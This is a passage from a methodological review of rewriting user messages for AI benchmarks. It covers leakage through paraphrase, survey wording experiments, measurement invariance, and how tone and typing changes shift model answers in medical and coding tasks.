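Strict rules also conflict with the privacy argument for rewriting. Kim and colleagues point out that recorded sessions can contain private code, passwords and identifying details. A paraphrase that preserves every name and file path preserves this private information too. Huang and colleagues publish their originals, which were already public in WildChat, so privacy is not their reason for rewriting.

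### Rewriting against training-data leakage

A model that has trained on a test's questions can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) describes an early attempt to repair leaked benchmarks by rewording them. A language model paraphrases each item, or translates it into another language and back. The method discards versions whose meaning has changed, then keeps the one least similar to the original.

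The researchers simulated a leak by putting a test item in the prompt as a worked example, then testing the model on the same item. The table gives accuracy in percent for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, on the benchmarks MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and COPA (everyday cause and effect).

| Benchmark | No leak | Leaked, same wording | Leaked, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
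| MMLU | 59.0 | 73.7 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 12.3 | 64.3 | 50.7 |
| COPA | 90.0 | 92.0 | 75.0 |

On MMLU, rewording removed the whole advantage from the leak. On GSM8K, the leak added 52 points and rewording removed only 14 of them, probably because a reworded arithmetic problem keeps the same numbers and answer. On COPA, the leak added only 2 points, but the score on the reworded items was 17 points lower, which suggests that rewording made the items harder or damaged some of them. An evaluator who saw only the last two columns could easily mistake that drop for the effect of a leak.

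In the same year, Yang and colleagues studied whether rewording can hide test items in training data. Developers commonly clean this data by searching it for long runs of words that also appear in a test. Yang and colleagues used a strong language model to reword test items until such a search no longer found them. In one item, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". They then trained Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model, on the reworded items and tested it on the originals. Its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, about the level of GPT-4 at the time. The training was far more intensive than an accidental leak would be, with 16 passes over the test set in the MMLU experiment. Still, it showed that a model can learn a test from a paraphrase, so a published rewrite can leak just as an original can.

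In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how much protection a paraphrase gives when the original test item has leaked. They trained four models, four times each, on the exact wording of a hundred test items. Compared with items that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. By this estimate, 76% of the advantage survives a paraphrase. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 50% to 113%, but even at the lower end, rewording removes only half of the advantage. Opoku and Banahene also cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who tried twenty ways of updating a benchmark. No method that preserved the meaning made a significant difference across all the benchmarks tested.

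Leaks of this kind seem to be common. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found texts equivalent in content to every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and to 76% of the problems in a set from the CodeForces programming contests. None of the standard cleaning methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of these texts. When they trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and about as much on the other half, which it had not seen in any wording.

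A targeted rewrite should be better protected against memorization than a paraphrase, because it asks something new. But if training on part of a benchmark also helps with the unseen part, as that last result suggests, new content in a familiar format does not give full protection. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies the ways tests leak, treats this as a failure of construct validity. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that a reworded test, once leaked, becomes another source of contamination, and one that is even harder to counter by rewording.

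All of these experiments used questions with correct answers. A message about a lonely evening has no correct answer to memorize, so leakage would have to work differently. For example, a company might train its model to reply carefully to the benchmark's messages, but the model might not reply as carefully to similar messages from real users. It is unknown how much of this effect would remain if the benchmark's messages were rewritten.

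Huang and colleagues use a private test set, rather than rewriting, to guard against models training on the test data. In May 2026 they published their 969 messages, both originals and rewrites, but withheld a separate set of 229 longer conversations and their labels. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, have the lowest violation rates on both sets, which suggests that their results do not come only from training on the public messages. The private conversations also come from WildChat, so only their selection and labels are secret, and a model may have been trained on the text.

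### What each control guarantees

The table lists the controls that Huang and colleagues apply to their rewrites.

| Control | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a near-miss | A real user brought up the topic | Whether any user would ask the rewritten question |
| A reply must break the rule | One of three older models broke it once, in the judge's view | How often that model would do so again, and how newer models behave |
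| Not ranked least human-like of four | The judge found at least one original less convincing | Whether real users often write this way |
| Similarity of at least 0.75 | The rewrite stays close to its source in topic and vocabulary | Changes in tone, certainty, negation or the question itself |
| Reading by hand | A person found the rewrite acceptable | Whether another reader would agree |

The ranking is a stricter test than it may sound. A judge that guessed at random would pass three rewrites in four, while Claude Opus 4.6, as the judge, passed fewer than half. Seven people who compared rewrites with originals failed to pick out the real messages. However, the ranking only tests whether messages sound human. Someone may well have typed a message like the rewritten one from Leeds, but the ranking doesn't show how common such messages are.

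These controls don't compare a model's behavior on a rewrite with its behavior on the source message, so they put no limit on how large the rewriting effect could be. Targeted rewrites can't be used to estimate how often a fault occurs in real traffic anyway, so the case for them has to rest on the faults they reveal. If a person could plausibly have typed the message, a model that answers it by claiming to feel lonely too has a real fault, and a successor that does so less often has improved in at least that respect. That improvement may not extend to the messages people actually send. Huang and colleagues already have the source of every rewrite, so a paired comparison would take only one more reply per rewrite from each model.

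## The case for treating every rewrite as a new question

Survey researchers and exam designers, who have worked with reworded questions for much longer than AI evaluators have, usually follow a stricter rule than any of the controls above. They treat a reworded question as a new instrument until someone has shown that it gives the same results as the old one. Under that rule, even a paraphrase that keeps every fact, every "not" and every spelling mistake would need its own evidence. The rule comes from experiments in which some small changes in wording shifted answers by 20 percentage points or more, while others that looked just as important had no effect.

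### Split-ballot experiments

Survey researchers test the effect of wording with a split ballot. They randomly divide a sample into two halves and ask each half a different version of the question. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold much the same opinions, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording.

Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes the best-known example, which Donald Rugg published in 1941. Half the sample heard "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". In the first group, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second group would forbid them.

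Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated this experiment once in 1974 and twice in 1976. It was part of a larger program, and their archive, *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*, holds data from over 200 experiments in 34 surveys. The table shows the share of people who gave the tolerant answer to each version of the speeches question, as reported in Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's 1981 book.

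| Survey | Would not forbid the speeches | Would allow the speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Rugg's experiment | 46% | 25% |
| 1974 and 1976 | nearly 80% | about 55% |

Americans had become much more tolerant, but the gap between the wordings remained. A researcher who used the same wording both times would have found a rise of 30 to 34 points. Using "forbid" in the first survey and "allow" in the second would have shown a rise of only 9 points, and reversing the order would have shown about 55. An evaluator who tests one model on original messages and its successor on rewrites risks misjudging the difference between the models in the same way.

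An even larger gap appeared in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) reports that in 1985, 64.7% of people thought the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", and 19.3% thought it spent too little on "welfare". Across surveys by several organizations since 1968, the gap between questions about the poor and questions about welfare averaged 39 points.

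Many changes of wording have no such effect. Schuman and Presser replaced "abortion" with "ending a pregnancy", and the answers stayed the same. Even "forbid" and "allow" do not always differ. In the 1989 General Social Survey, 34% would forbid a speech by an "admitted communist" and 35% would not allow it. Frankovic considers double-digit differences the exception. Bregje Holleman's meta-analysis of the forbid/allow experiments since 1940 found a fairly large average effect, but its size varied enormously from one question to another (*Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, 2010). This unpredictability supports the strict position better than the size of the largest effects does, because experts would not need to test changes if they could tell in advance which were harmless.

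### Why near-synonyms change answers

Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, proposed instead that the gap comes from people who don't care either way, and supported this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. Indifferent people see no reason to forbid a speech or to endorse it, so they answer no to both questions.

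This explanation can reproduce Rugg's figures exactly. Suppose 54% of people want to ban the speeches, 25% want to permit them and 21% are indifferent. The "forbid" question then gets 54% yes, and the "allow" question gets 75% no, from the 54% and the 21% combined. The 21% is just the gap between the two results, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation, but it shows how two questions can give different results without anyone changing their mind. Holleman similarly concluded in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* that both words measure the same attitude, but that people translate it into a yes or a no differently depending on the word.

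Questions about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" overlap, but they seem to measure somewhat different opinions. Smith used 20 questions about race and found that support for spending was about as strongly associated with racial attitudes under either wording, which counts against the popular theory that "welfare" was a code word for race. But people who opposed more spending on welfare tended to think their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly less likely to think so. Smith concludes that "welfare" also brings to mind waste and bureaucracy.

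Rewriting a user's message could distort a test's score or change what the test measures. If correcting the spelling makes a chatbot slightly more reserved, the test still measures the same behavior, and an evaluator can estimate the shift by running both versions. The targeted rewrite of the Leeds message changes the behavior being measured. A chatbot that claims feelings in reply to the original has volunteered the claim, but in reply to the rewrite it is answering a question about them. An evaluator can't correct for this by adjusting the score, because the rewrite no longer tests whether the chatbot volunteers the claim.

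Wording can also affect more than the immediate answer. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which 655 participants read arguments for and against a proposal, such as allowing barbecues in public parks. Those who considered whether to forbid it moved further from their initial opinion than those who considered whether to allow it. If chatbots behave at all similarly, a rewritten opening message could alter a long conversation well after the first reply.

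### Comparisons are safer than percentages, but not safe

Experienced survey researchers rarely take a single percentage at face value. They concentrate on comparisons, for instance between men and women or between two years (Kalton and Schuman, 1982, *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*). They assume that the wording shifts everyone's answers by the same amount, so the shift cancels out. Schuman and Presser called this assumption "form-resistant correlation". An evaluator who admits that rewriting distorts a benchmark's rates but still trusts its ranking of models makes the same assumption.

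Kalton and Schuman consider it reasonable in many cases to assume that differences between groups hold when a question's form changes, but they warn against relying on that assumption uncritically. In one failure they report, people were asked what they most wanted in a job. Men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from a printed list, but that difference disappeared when people answered in their own words.

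Rasinski (1988), in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, found cases in which changing the wording reversed which of two groups was more likely to think the country spent too little. The table gives the share of each group who thought so.

| Year and wording | High school graduates | People with some college education |
|---|---|---|
| 1984, law enforcement | 65.3% | 53.5% |
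| 1984, halting crime | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| 1986, welfare | 18.3% | 23.5% |
| 1986, assistance to the poor | 64.8% | 57.3% |

On crime, the change in wording shifted support for spending by almost 22 points in the college group and by about 3 among high school graduates. Whether more educated people support spending more or less therefore depends on the wording of the question. But Rasinski tested many combinations of issue, year and type of person, and both reversals were statistically significant in only one year, so one of them could be a fluke. A smaller difference between men and women on the welfare wording appeared two years in a row.

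### Parallel forms and cloned items

Exam designers write several versions of an exam so that candidates who sit it early can't pass the questions on to those who sit it later. They want the versions to give the same result even though the questions differ. Two versions are parallel forms if every candidate has the same expected score on both, with the same amount of random error. The expected score is the average a candidate would get over many sittings without learning anything in between.

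A language model can answer the same message a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can estimate its expected score by averaging the results. People remember earlier attempts, so exam designers have to estimate expected scores indirectly. Researchers can therefore check more easily with models than with people whether two versions of a question are parallel, meaning that each test-taker has the same expected score and error variance on both.

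Test theory also defines weaker relationships than parallelism, which correspond to the three claims an evaluator may want to make. Let *F* be a model's rate of some behavior on the selected originals and *G* its rate on their rewrites.

| Relationship, if it holds for every model | What the rewrites can show |
|---|---|
| *G* = *F* | Each model's rate on the originals |
| *G* = *F* + *c*, with the same *c* for all models | How much the models differ |
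| *G* = *a* + *bF*, with the same *a* and *b* for all models and *b* above zero | The order of the models |

Each relationship in the table includes the ones above it as special cases. Even if the first holds, we can recover only the rate on the selected messages, so the selection effect remains. In the last, which test designers call congeneric, the two versions measure the same thing on different scales. Holleman tested whether "forbid" and "allow" questions are related in this way, first with attitudes to the environment and then with attitudes to ethnic groups.

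Designers produce parallel items in bulk by cloning a question that works, using a template to vary it. A clone keeps the features that should affect difficulty, called radicals, and changes those that should not, called incidentals. In the arithmetic problem about ducks that lay 16 eggs a day, the number of steps in the calculation is a radical, while the choice of ducks or hens, or of "lay" or "produce", is an incidental.

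The labels are predictions and can be wrong. The rewording of the COPA questions about cause and effect was supposed to change only incidental details, but accuracy dropped on the reworded questions, so that label was probably wrong.

In a benchmark of chatbot behavior, a message's "difficulty" is how readily it brings out the behavior. A paraphrase is an attempt at a clone, a new message with the same difficulty. A targeted rewrite deliberately changes a radical, a feature that affects difficulty. The rewriter may also change features that seem incidental, such as a "lol" or a missing capital letter. Only an experiment can show whether those features affect difficulty, and the answer may differ from one behavior to another.

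### When a rewrite is unfair to a model

A question can also be harder for one group of people than for another group of equal ability, which test designers call differential item functioning. For example, pupils who are good at arithmetic may get a problem about cricket scores wrong if they have never seen the game.

The broader requirement is measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in the same way across groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) uses it to argue against giving language models personality tests written for people. In the usual model, a person's answer to an item is an intercept, plus a loading times the underlying trait, plus noise. The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and the intercept is the typical answer when the trait is zero. If the loadings match across groups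 but the intercepts differ, equal scores no longer imply equal trait levels.

For rewritten messages, the groups are the models. A rewrite is unfair between two models if it changes their scores by different amounts. Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B on 200 original messages and their rewrites, and each model replies once to every message.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with the behavior, originals | 60 (30%) | 48 (24%) |
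| Verdict went from no to yes | 18 | 40 |
| Verdict went from yes to no | 10 | 12 |
| Replies with the behavior, rewrites | 68 (34%) | 76 (38%) |
| Change | +4 points | +14 points |

B shows the behavior less often than A on the original messages but more often on the rewrites. Rewriting raises B's rate by 14 points and A's by 4, a difference of 10 points. If rewriting affected both models equally, chance would typically produce a difference of about 4 points, so 10 is fairly strong evidence that the rewriting is unfair to B.

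The effect of a rewrite can be measured in percentage points or in odds. If a rewrite takes one model from 2% to 4% and another from 20% to 33%, the second change is far larger in points, but the odds of the behavior roughly double in both models. Evaluators should test fairness on the same scale they use to compare models, and they should choose that scale before seeing the results, because the same data can look fair on one scale and unfair on the other.

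The classical method is awkward to apply to AI benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which studies translated benchmarks, points out that the method needs groups matched on ability, but language itself changes how well models perform overall. The paper instead compares the rank order of all the items across languages. Rewrites create the same problem. If one rewriter's style raises model B's score on every item, it also raises B's total score, so matching models on total score would hide the effect. The original messages avoid this by giving each model a baseline unaffected by the rewriter.

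### Measurement theory and AI benchmarks

Since 2025, several groups have urged AI evaluators to adopt these ideas. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, set out four levels: the loose everyday concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. For emotional claims by chatbots, the instrument would be the messages together with the judge and its instructions. The Leeds example shows that rewriting, usually seen as a change to the instrument, can also change the definition, from volunteered claims to claims of any kind, while the benchmark's name stays the same.

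In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish claims about criteria from claims about constructs. A criterion is something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the problems in a particular textbook, while a construct is abstract, like mathematical reasoning. The further a claim goes beyond what the evaluator measured, the more evidence it needs. A model's rate on a set of rewrites is a criterion, so a claim about it needs little evidence beyond the measurement. The model's rate on real traffic is also a criterion, at least for the company that holds the traffic, and comparing it with the rate on the rewrites is the way to support a claim about it. "This model tends to foster dependence" is a claim about a construct and would need several kinds of evidence.

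*Measuring what Matters* defines face validity as whether a test looks, on its surface, like a good representation of what it is meant to measure. Existing controls on rewriting include asking a judge or a reader whether a rewrite sounds human, which checks something close to face validity. Content validity, which is whether a test covers all the important parts of its subject, depends more on which messages the evaluator selects.

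Two further checks use the scores themselves. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that measures of the same thing should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other things (discriminant validity). An evaluator could test models for flattery and for invented personal histories, using both original messages and rewrites for each. Across many models, scores on the flattery rewrites should correlate with scores on the flattery originals. If they correlate more strongly with scores on the personal-history rewrites, the benchmark is probably measuring how models respond to the rewriter. These checks need only the scores that a paired test already produces, but with a handful of models the correlations would be too uncertain to mean much.

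### People, models and the cost of checking

One objection is that the survey experiments studied people, and a chatbot is not like an indifferent citizen. Another is that most messages to a chatbot don't ask for its opinion, but this objection is weaker because wording affects answers to factual questions too. Kalton and Schuman cite an experiment on family income in which interviewers went through a series of thresholds. When interviewers started from the lowest threshold, 37.5% of people reported an income of at least $15,000, compared with 63.7% when they started from the highest.

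In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested whether models react to wording as people do, partly with questions that Schuman and Presser had used. The nine models generally failed to reproduce the human pattern. Some also changed their answers in response to typing errors, which do not significantly change people's answers. The researchers compared only the direction of the effects with the human ones, not their size, and used American survey questions in English. Their models are now three years old, and current ones may well be steadier. Still, the result weakens the reply, because nobody can use the human experiments to predict which rewrites will matter to a model, and a change that is harmless for people may still affect a model's answers.

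The original wording of a user's message has a special status that the wording of a survey question lacks. Neither "forbid" nor "allow" is the correct way to ask about free speech, and Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)"*, would rather have both versions, since each reveals something different about public attitudes. But a claim about a chatbot's real traffic is about the messages people typed, in the words they used. For a more general claim, such as how a chatbot treats lonely users, one user's phrasing is only one of many possible ones, and a set of varied rewrites might cover the subject better.

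The stronger objection is the amount of testing required. Salaudeen and colleagues themselves consider it intractable to build a tailored evaluation for every claim, and prefer to ask what existing evaluations can support. The number of replies needed for each rewrite depends heavily on what the evaluator wants to know. If the behavior occurs about half the time, an evaluator needs about 400 replies to the rewrite and 400 to its source to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Testing all 647 rewrites in *Eudaimonia* this way would take more than 500,000 replies per model, and about 15 million for 29 model settings. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 32 of the 647 would also look faulty by chance, even if none were.

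Measuring the average effect of rewriting takes far fewer replies. Collecting one reply to each rewrite and one to its source takes 1,294 replies per model. If the verdict differs in a fifth of the pairs, this estimates the average effect to within about 3 or 4 points. Large effects in opposite directions could still average out to near zero, so an evaluator might also test 30 randomly chosen rewrites in detail, which would take about 24,000 replies per model. Both tests require the source messages, which is a problem when the messages were rewritten to keep them private.

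Survey researchers don't test every wording either. Schuman once ran a survey for a medical society on the use of animals from pounds in research, and insisted that an opponent of the practice help write the questions. The two sides agreed on the wording of all but two questions, and Schuman ran split ballots on those. One difference in wording barely mattered, and the other clearly did. To guard against wording effects more generally, Kalton and Schuman recommend measuring anything important with several questions that differ in form, wording and context. A benchmark could similarly use several rewriters with different styles, but if they are all language models, they may share habits that remain despite the different styles.

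A successful check also applies only to the models it tested. A set of rewrites may affect two current models equally but have a larger effect on next year's model, which is trained differently. Evaluators can run both the source messages and the rewrites on each new model instead of assuming that last year's result still holds.

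## What rewriting does to register and emotional tone

A rewriter usually changes how a message sounds, even when the evaluator asked only for different words. Experiments on coding tasks largely support the argument that these changes are harmless because a capital letter or a "please" contains no information about the task, but experiments on medical advice do not. Nearly all the evidence on emotional conversations, where tone probably matters most, is indirect.

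### One message, eight features

Suppose someone types this to a chatbot: "he hasnt come home and its 2am, not answering. i keep thinking its my fault?? maybe im overreacting idk. what do i do". A model asked to paraphrase it might write: "My partner has not returned home this evening and is not responding to my calls. I am concerned that I may have contributed to the situation. What steps would you recommend I take?" The table compares these two invented texts and lists a way to measure each feature.

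| Feature | Original | Tidied rewrite | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | "hasnt", "??", no capitals | All corrected | Count errors, or have a judge rate the grammar |
| Length | 23 words | 33 words | Count words |
| Fragments | "not answering" | "is not responding to my calls" | Count clauses with no subject or no verb |
| Hedging | "maybe im overreacting idk" | "I may have contributed" | Count hedging phrases, or label how certain the user sounds |
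| Politeness | "what do i do" | "What steps would you recommend" | Have a judge rate it |
| Urgency | "its 2am" | "this evening" | Have a judge rate it |
| Distress | "i keep thinking its my fault" | "I am concerned" | Count emotion words, or grade the message against a description |
| Missing context | "he" could be anyone | "My partner" | List the kinds of information the message contains |

A count of hedging phrases would show little difference, because the rewrite still has a "may". But the original user is unsure whether anything is wrong, while the user in the rewrite is unsure only how much they are to blame. The rewriter has also decided that "he" is a partner, and the right advice is quite different if he is the user's 14-year-old son.

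Judges can rate several of these features at once. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score messages from 1 to 5 on grammar, politeness, variety of vocabulary, informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity. Their emotional intensity scale covers both frustration and urgency, so it could not separate time pressure from emotional distress.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests chatbots on simulated users in distress, grades distress by how well the person is coping. A mildly distressed user still jokes and plays the problem down. A moderately distressed user struggles with daily life, and the chatbot becomes one of the few things that still works for them. Under the instructions, the simulated user must keep even long messages "plain and unpolished", a quality that tidying removes.

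One person's messages differ from each other, so any measured shift should be compared with that variation. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales the difference between model and human writing by the normal variation between two consecutive passages of human text. For chat messages, an evaluator could use the variation between two messages from the same user.

### Models write dense, formal prose

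In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, then used the linguist Douglas Biber's list of 66 features of grammar and vocabulary to compare each continuation with what the human author had written next.

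GPT-4o used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often as people did, and present participial clauses ("checking her phone, she sat down") 5.3 times as often. Llama 3 models trained only to continue text stayed close to human rates, but the versions trained to follow instructions were far from them. Rewriting a message requires following instructions, so the rewriter is nearly always a model with this denser style.

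Those models were writing new text. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied revision, which is closer to paraphrasing. They had three newer models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Even when the instructions asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. When the students revised their own essays, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. Losing pronouns matters more in a message about a bad night than in an essay, because such a message relies heavily on "i" and "my".

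Emotional words became more common after rewriting. Abdulhai and colleagues counted the words in each essay that the NRC Emotion Lexicon tags with emotions such as fear or joy. In general revisions, positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. This may mean that models make writing more emotional. But the count misses cues such as a double question mark or the time of day, so a rewrite could contain more emotion words and still sound calmer. The essays were about cars, so they can't show which of these happens to a distressed message.

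Rewriting also makes different people's texts more alike. Sourati and colleagues, in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), had three models polish 1,000 human texts from Reddit and 1,000 from academic papers. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published study, reports that rewriting cut the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Yet 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original. A rewritten benchmark could therefore keep every topic and pass a strict similarity check, but still lose much of the variation between terse and elaborate writers.

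An evaluator can tell the rewriter to preserve the register, as the rules in *SWE-WhatIf* do. Reinhart and colleagues gave their models a similar instruction, plus 500 words to imitate, and still got dense prose. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also reports that prompting reduced some stylistic differences only marginally. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator would have to measure the rewrites to know.

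### People write more roughly to chatbots

Zhang and Yu compared messages sent to human service agents with messages sent to chatbots. The messages to humans scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, but informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity did not differ significantly. An evaluator therefore can't treat rough wording as a sign that the user feels little. A rewriter that fixes the grammar and adds polite phrases such as "would you recommend" makes a message to a chatbot look more like a message to a person.

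Zhang and Yu also tested whether restyling messages helps a model classify them. They trained Mistral-7B, a small model, to recognize what users wanted, using only messages to human agents. They then tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots, which tend to be rougher, like their invented example "paris next month. flights hotels?" Restyling these messages to resemble the training data lowered accuracy by 1.9%, although it should have made them easier to classify. Zhang and Yu suspect that the rewriter obscured small cues to what the user wanted.

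The style of a message can also carry over into the reply. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) reports that, across eight languages, models adapt their word choice to the user's more strongly than people do in conversation. A formal rewrite will therefore probably get a more formal reply, in which a judge may find less warmth or intimacy. The study measured word choice, not emotional behavior, so the effect on warmth and intimacy is an inference.

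### Patient messages

The most detailed evidence that tone and typing can change a model's behavior comes from medicine. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) made nine kinds of changes to 61 cancer cases that GPT-4 had written and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving the medical facts alone. A small model, Llama-3-8B, made the text more uncertain or more "colorful" (dramatic or slangy), and swapped or removed the patient's gender. Simple rules made the other five changes, such as adding typing errors or putting everything in lower case.

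Four models, including GPT-4 and a specialist medical model, answered each version. Another model recorded whether each reply contained advice to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a resource such as a lab test. The researchers also reran the unchanged messages and subtracted the variation between runs. The table gives the remaining effects on advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

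| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The figures for colorful language are the largest but also the hardest to interpret. The colorful versions were on average about 18 words longer than the originals, so the small rewriter may have added content as well as dramatic language. The lower-case results are more convincing because changing capital letters can't add a symptom. If style were harmless, the lower-case figures should be close to zero.

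The direction of the effect is less clear. Upper case and lower case both moved advice towards less care, although they are opposite changes. Gourabathina and colleagues say they want to show that replies change, not that a given alteration reliably pushes them one way. They also made text rougher, whereas a benchmark's rewriter usually tidies it. If tidying has the opposite effect, a test on tidied messages would make a model look more willing to send patients to a doctor than it is with real messages.

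An overall score can hide these effects. On the patient messages, total accuracy did not change, even though the models wrongly withheld care more often. On a separate set of 1,333 exam-style cases, where the models had to name the disease, typing and gender changes lowered accuracy by about 7%. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Changing gender cues altered the home-care advice by 7 to 8 points, which matters for anonymization as well as for tone.

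People seem to be less affected by such changes than models are. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the researchers found in follow-up work that the same changes did not affect clinicians' accuracy. A human reader who approves a rewrite because it means the same thing may therefore misjudge whether a model will treat it the same way. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) is built to compare how people and models respond to changes of gender, style and format.

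Hedging deserves particular care in medical questions. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate when the user stated someone else's opinion assertively, and advises users to hedge. Suppose a user writes "my sister thinks its maybe shingles??" and the rewriter produces "My sister says it is shingles." The rewrite is shorter and clearer, but it removes the sister's uncertainty, which may make the model more likely to agree with her.

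GPT-4 and Llama 3 are old models by now, and current ones may react less to capital letters.

### Bug reports

Style is easier to separate from content in coding, because automatic tests show whether the model solved the problem. The widely used SWE-bench benchmarks take their tasks from bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These are usually long and formal, while a programmer talking to a coding agent may only type that something crashes and ask for a fix.

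*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang) used patterns from real chats with coding agents to turn formal reports into casual requests of this kind. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that those rewrites changed several things at once. If a model then solves fewer tasks, the cause could be the casual wording or the missing information.

Kim, Gwon and their team set out to separate tone from content. They first examined 718 real requests to coding agents and found that 87% were casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark's reports were formal. The content differed just as much. Of the real requests, 88% contained only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark's reports.

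They then had GPT-5.4 rewrite 381 benchmark tasks in a casual style, keeping code and error messages intact, and made versions with more or less information. When the requests contained as little information as real ones, the average solve rate across seven models was 6.4 percentage points lower.

| Change to the request | Average effect on tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Bug report: casual style, same information | 0.0 points |
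| Feature request: casual style, same information | −1.8 points |
| Bug report: drop extra details, environment and steps to reproduce | −1.8 points |
| Bug report: then drop the desired behavior | −8.0 points |
| Feature request: drop the reason for wanting it | −3.4 points |

None of the style effects was statistically significant. With fewer than 200 tasks of each type, the experiment could have missed an effect of a point or two, but style clearly mattered much less than stating what the program should do. This is the best evidence that wording without task content is safe to change.

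A rewriter can also damage a coding test without changing the style. If the user typed "this crashes on empty input" and the rewriter adds that the function should return an empty list, the request looks only slightly clearer, but the model under test no longer has to work out the most valuable piece of information in a bug report. The loss of information also moved one model from fourth place to second.

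Kim, Gwon and colleagues did not test the strongest coding models, which may be better at guessing what a user left out. A language model imitating users wrote their casual requests. Social benchmarks also differ from coding tests, which a program either passes or fails, because the behaviors in a social benchmark are partly matters of tone.

### Rewriting messages that had disappointed users

In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) rewrote WildChat messages to get better replies. They looked for points where a user showed dissatisfaction and had a model rewrite the user's previous message to express their needs more clearly. One of the original messages was just "Ruleta Casino". A chatbot answered each rewrite, and GPT-4o judged whether the new ending of the conversation was better than the old one.

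When GPT-4o was both rewriter and chatbot, the new ending won between 73.3% of comparisons (for creative and journalistic writing) and 86.8% (for questions about technology). These win rates mix the effect of the wording with the effect of a different chatbot, because the new replies came from GPT-4o, while the old ones, taken from the WildChat log, came from GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. Sarkar and colleagues did not have GPT-4o answer the unchanged messages, so we can't tell how much the wording alone improved the replies, if at all.

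Their own results suggest that the chatbot answering the messages accounts for a good part of it. When Llama-3-8B both wrote the rewrites and answered them, the new endings won 36.5% of the time. When GPT-4o answered Llama-3-8B's rewrites instead, the new endings won 58.9% of the time. With Ministral-3B, another small model, as the rewriter, the same switch raised the win rate from 42.6% to 66.8%.

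Two other features of the design probably raised the win rates. Every message in the study had already received a reply that disappointed someone, so a second attempt would often do better by chance. The judge also saw the rewritten message next to the new reply, so it may have rewarded the clearer question. The study could have avoided most of these problems by having GPT-4o reply to the original message too, and by showing the judge the replies without either version of the question.

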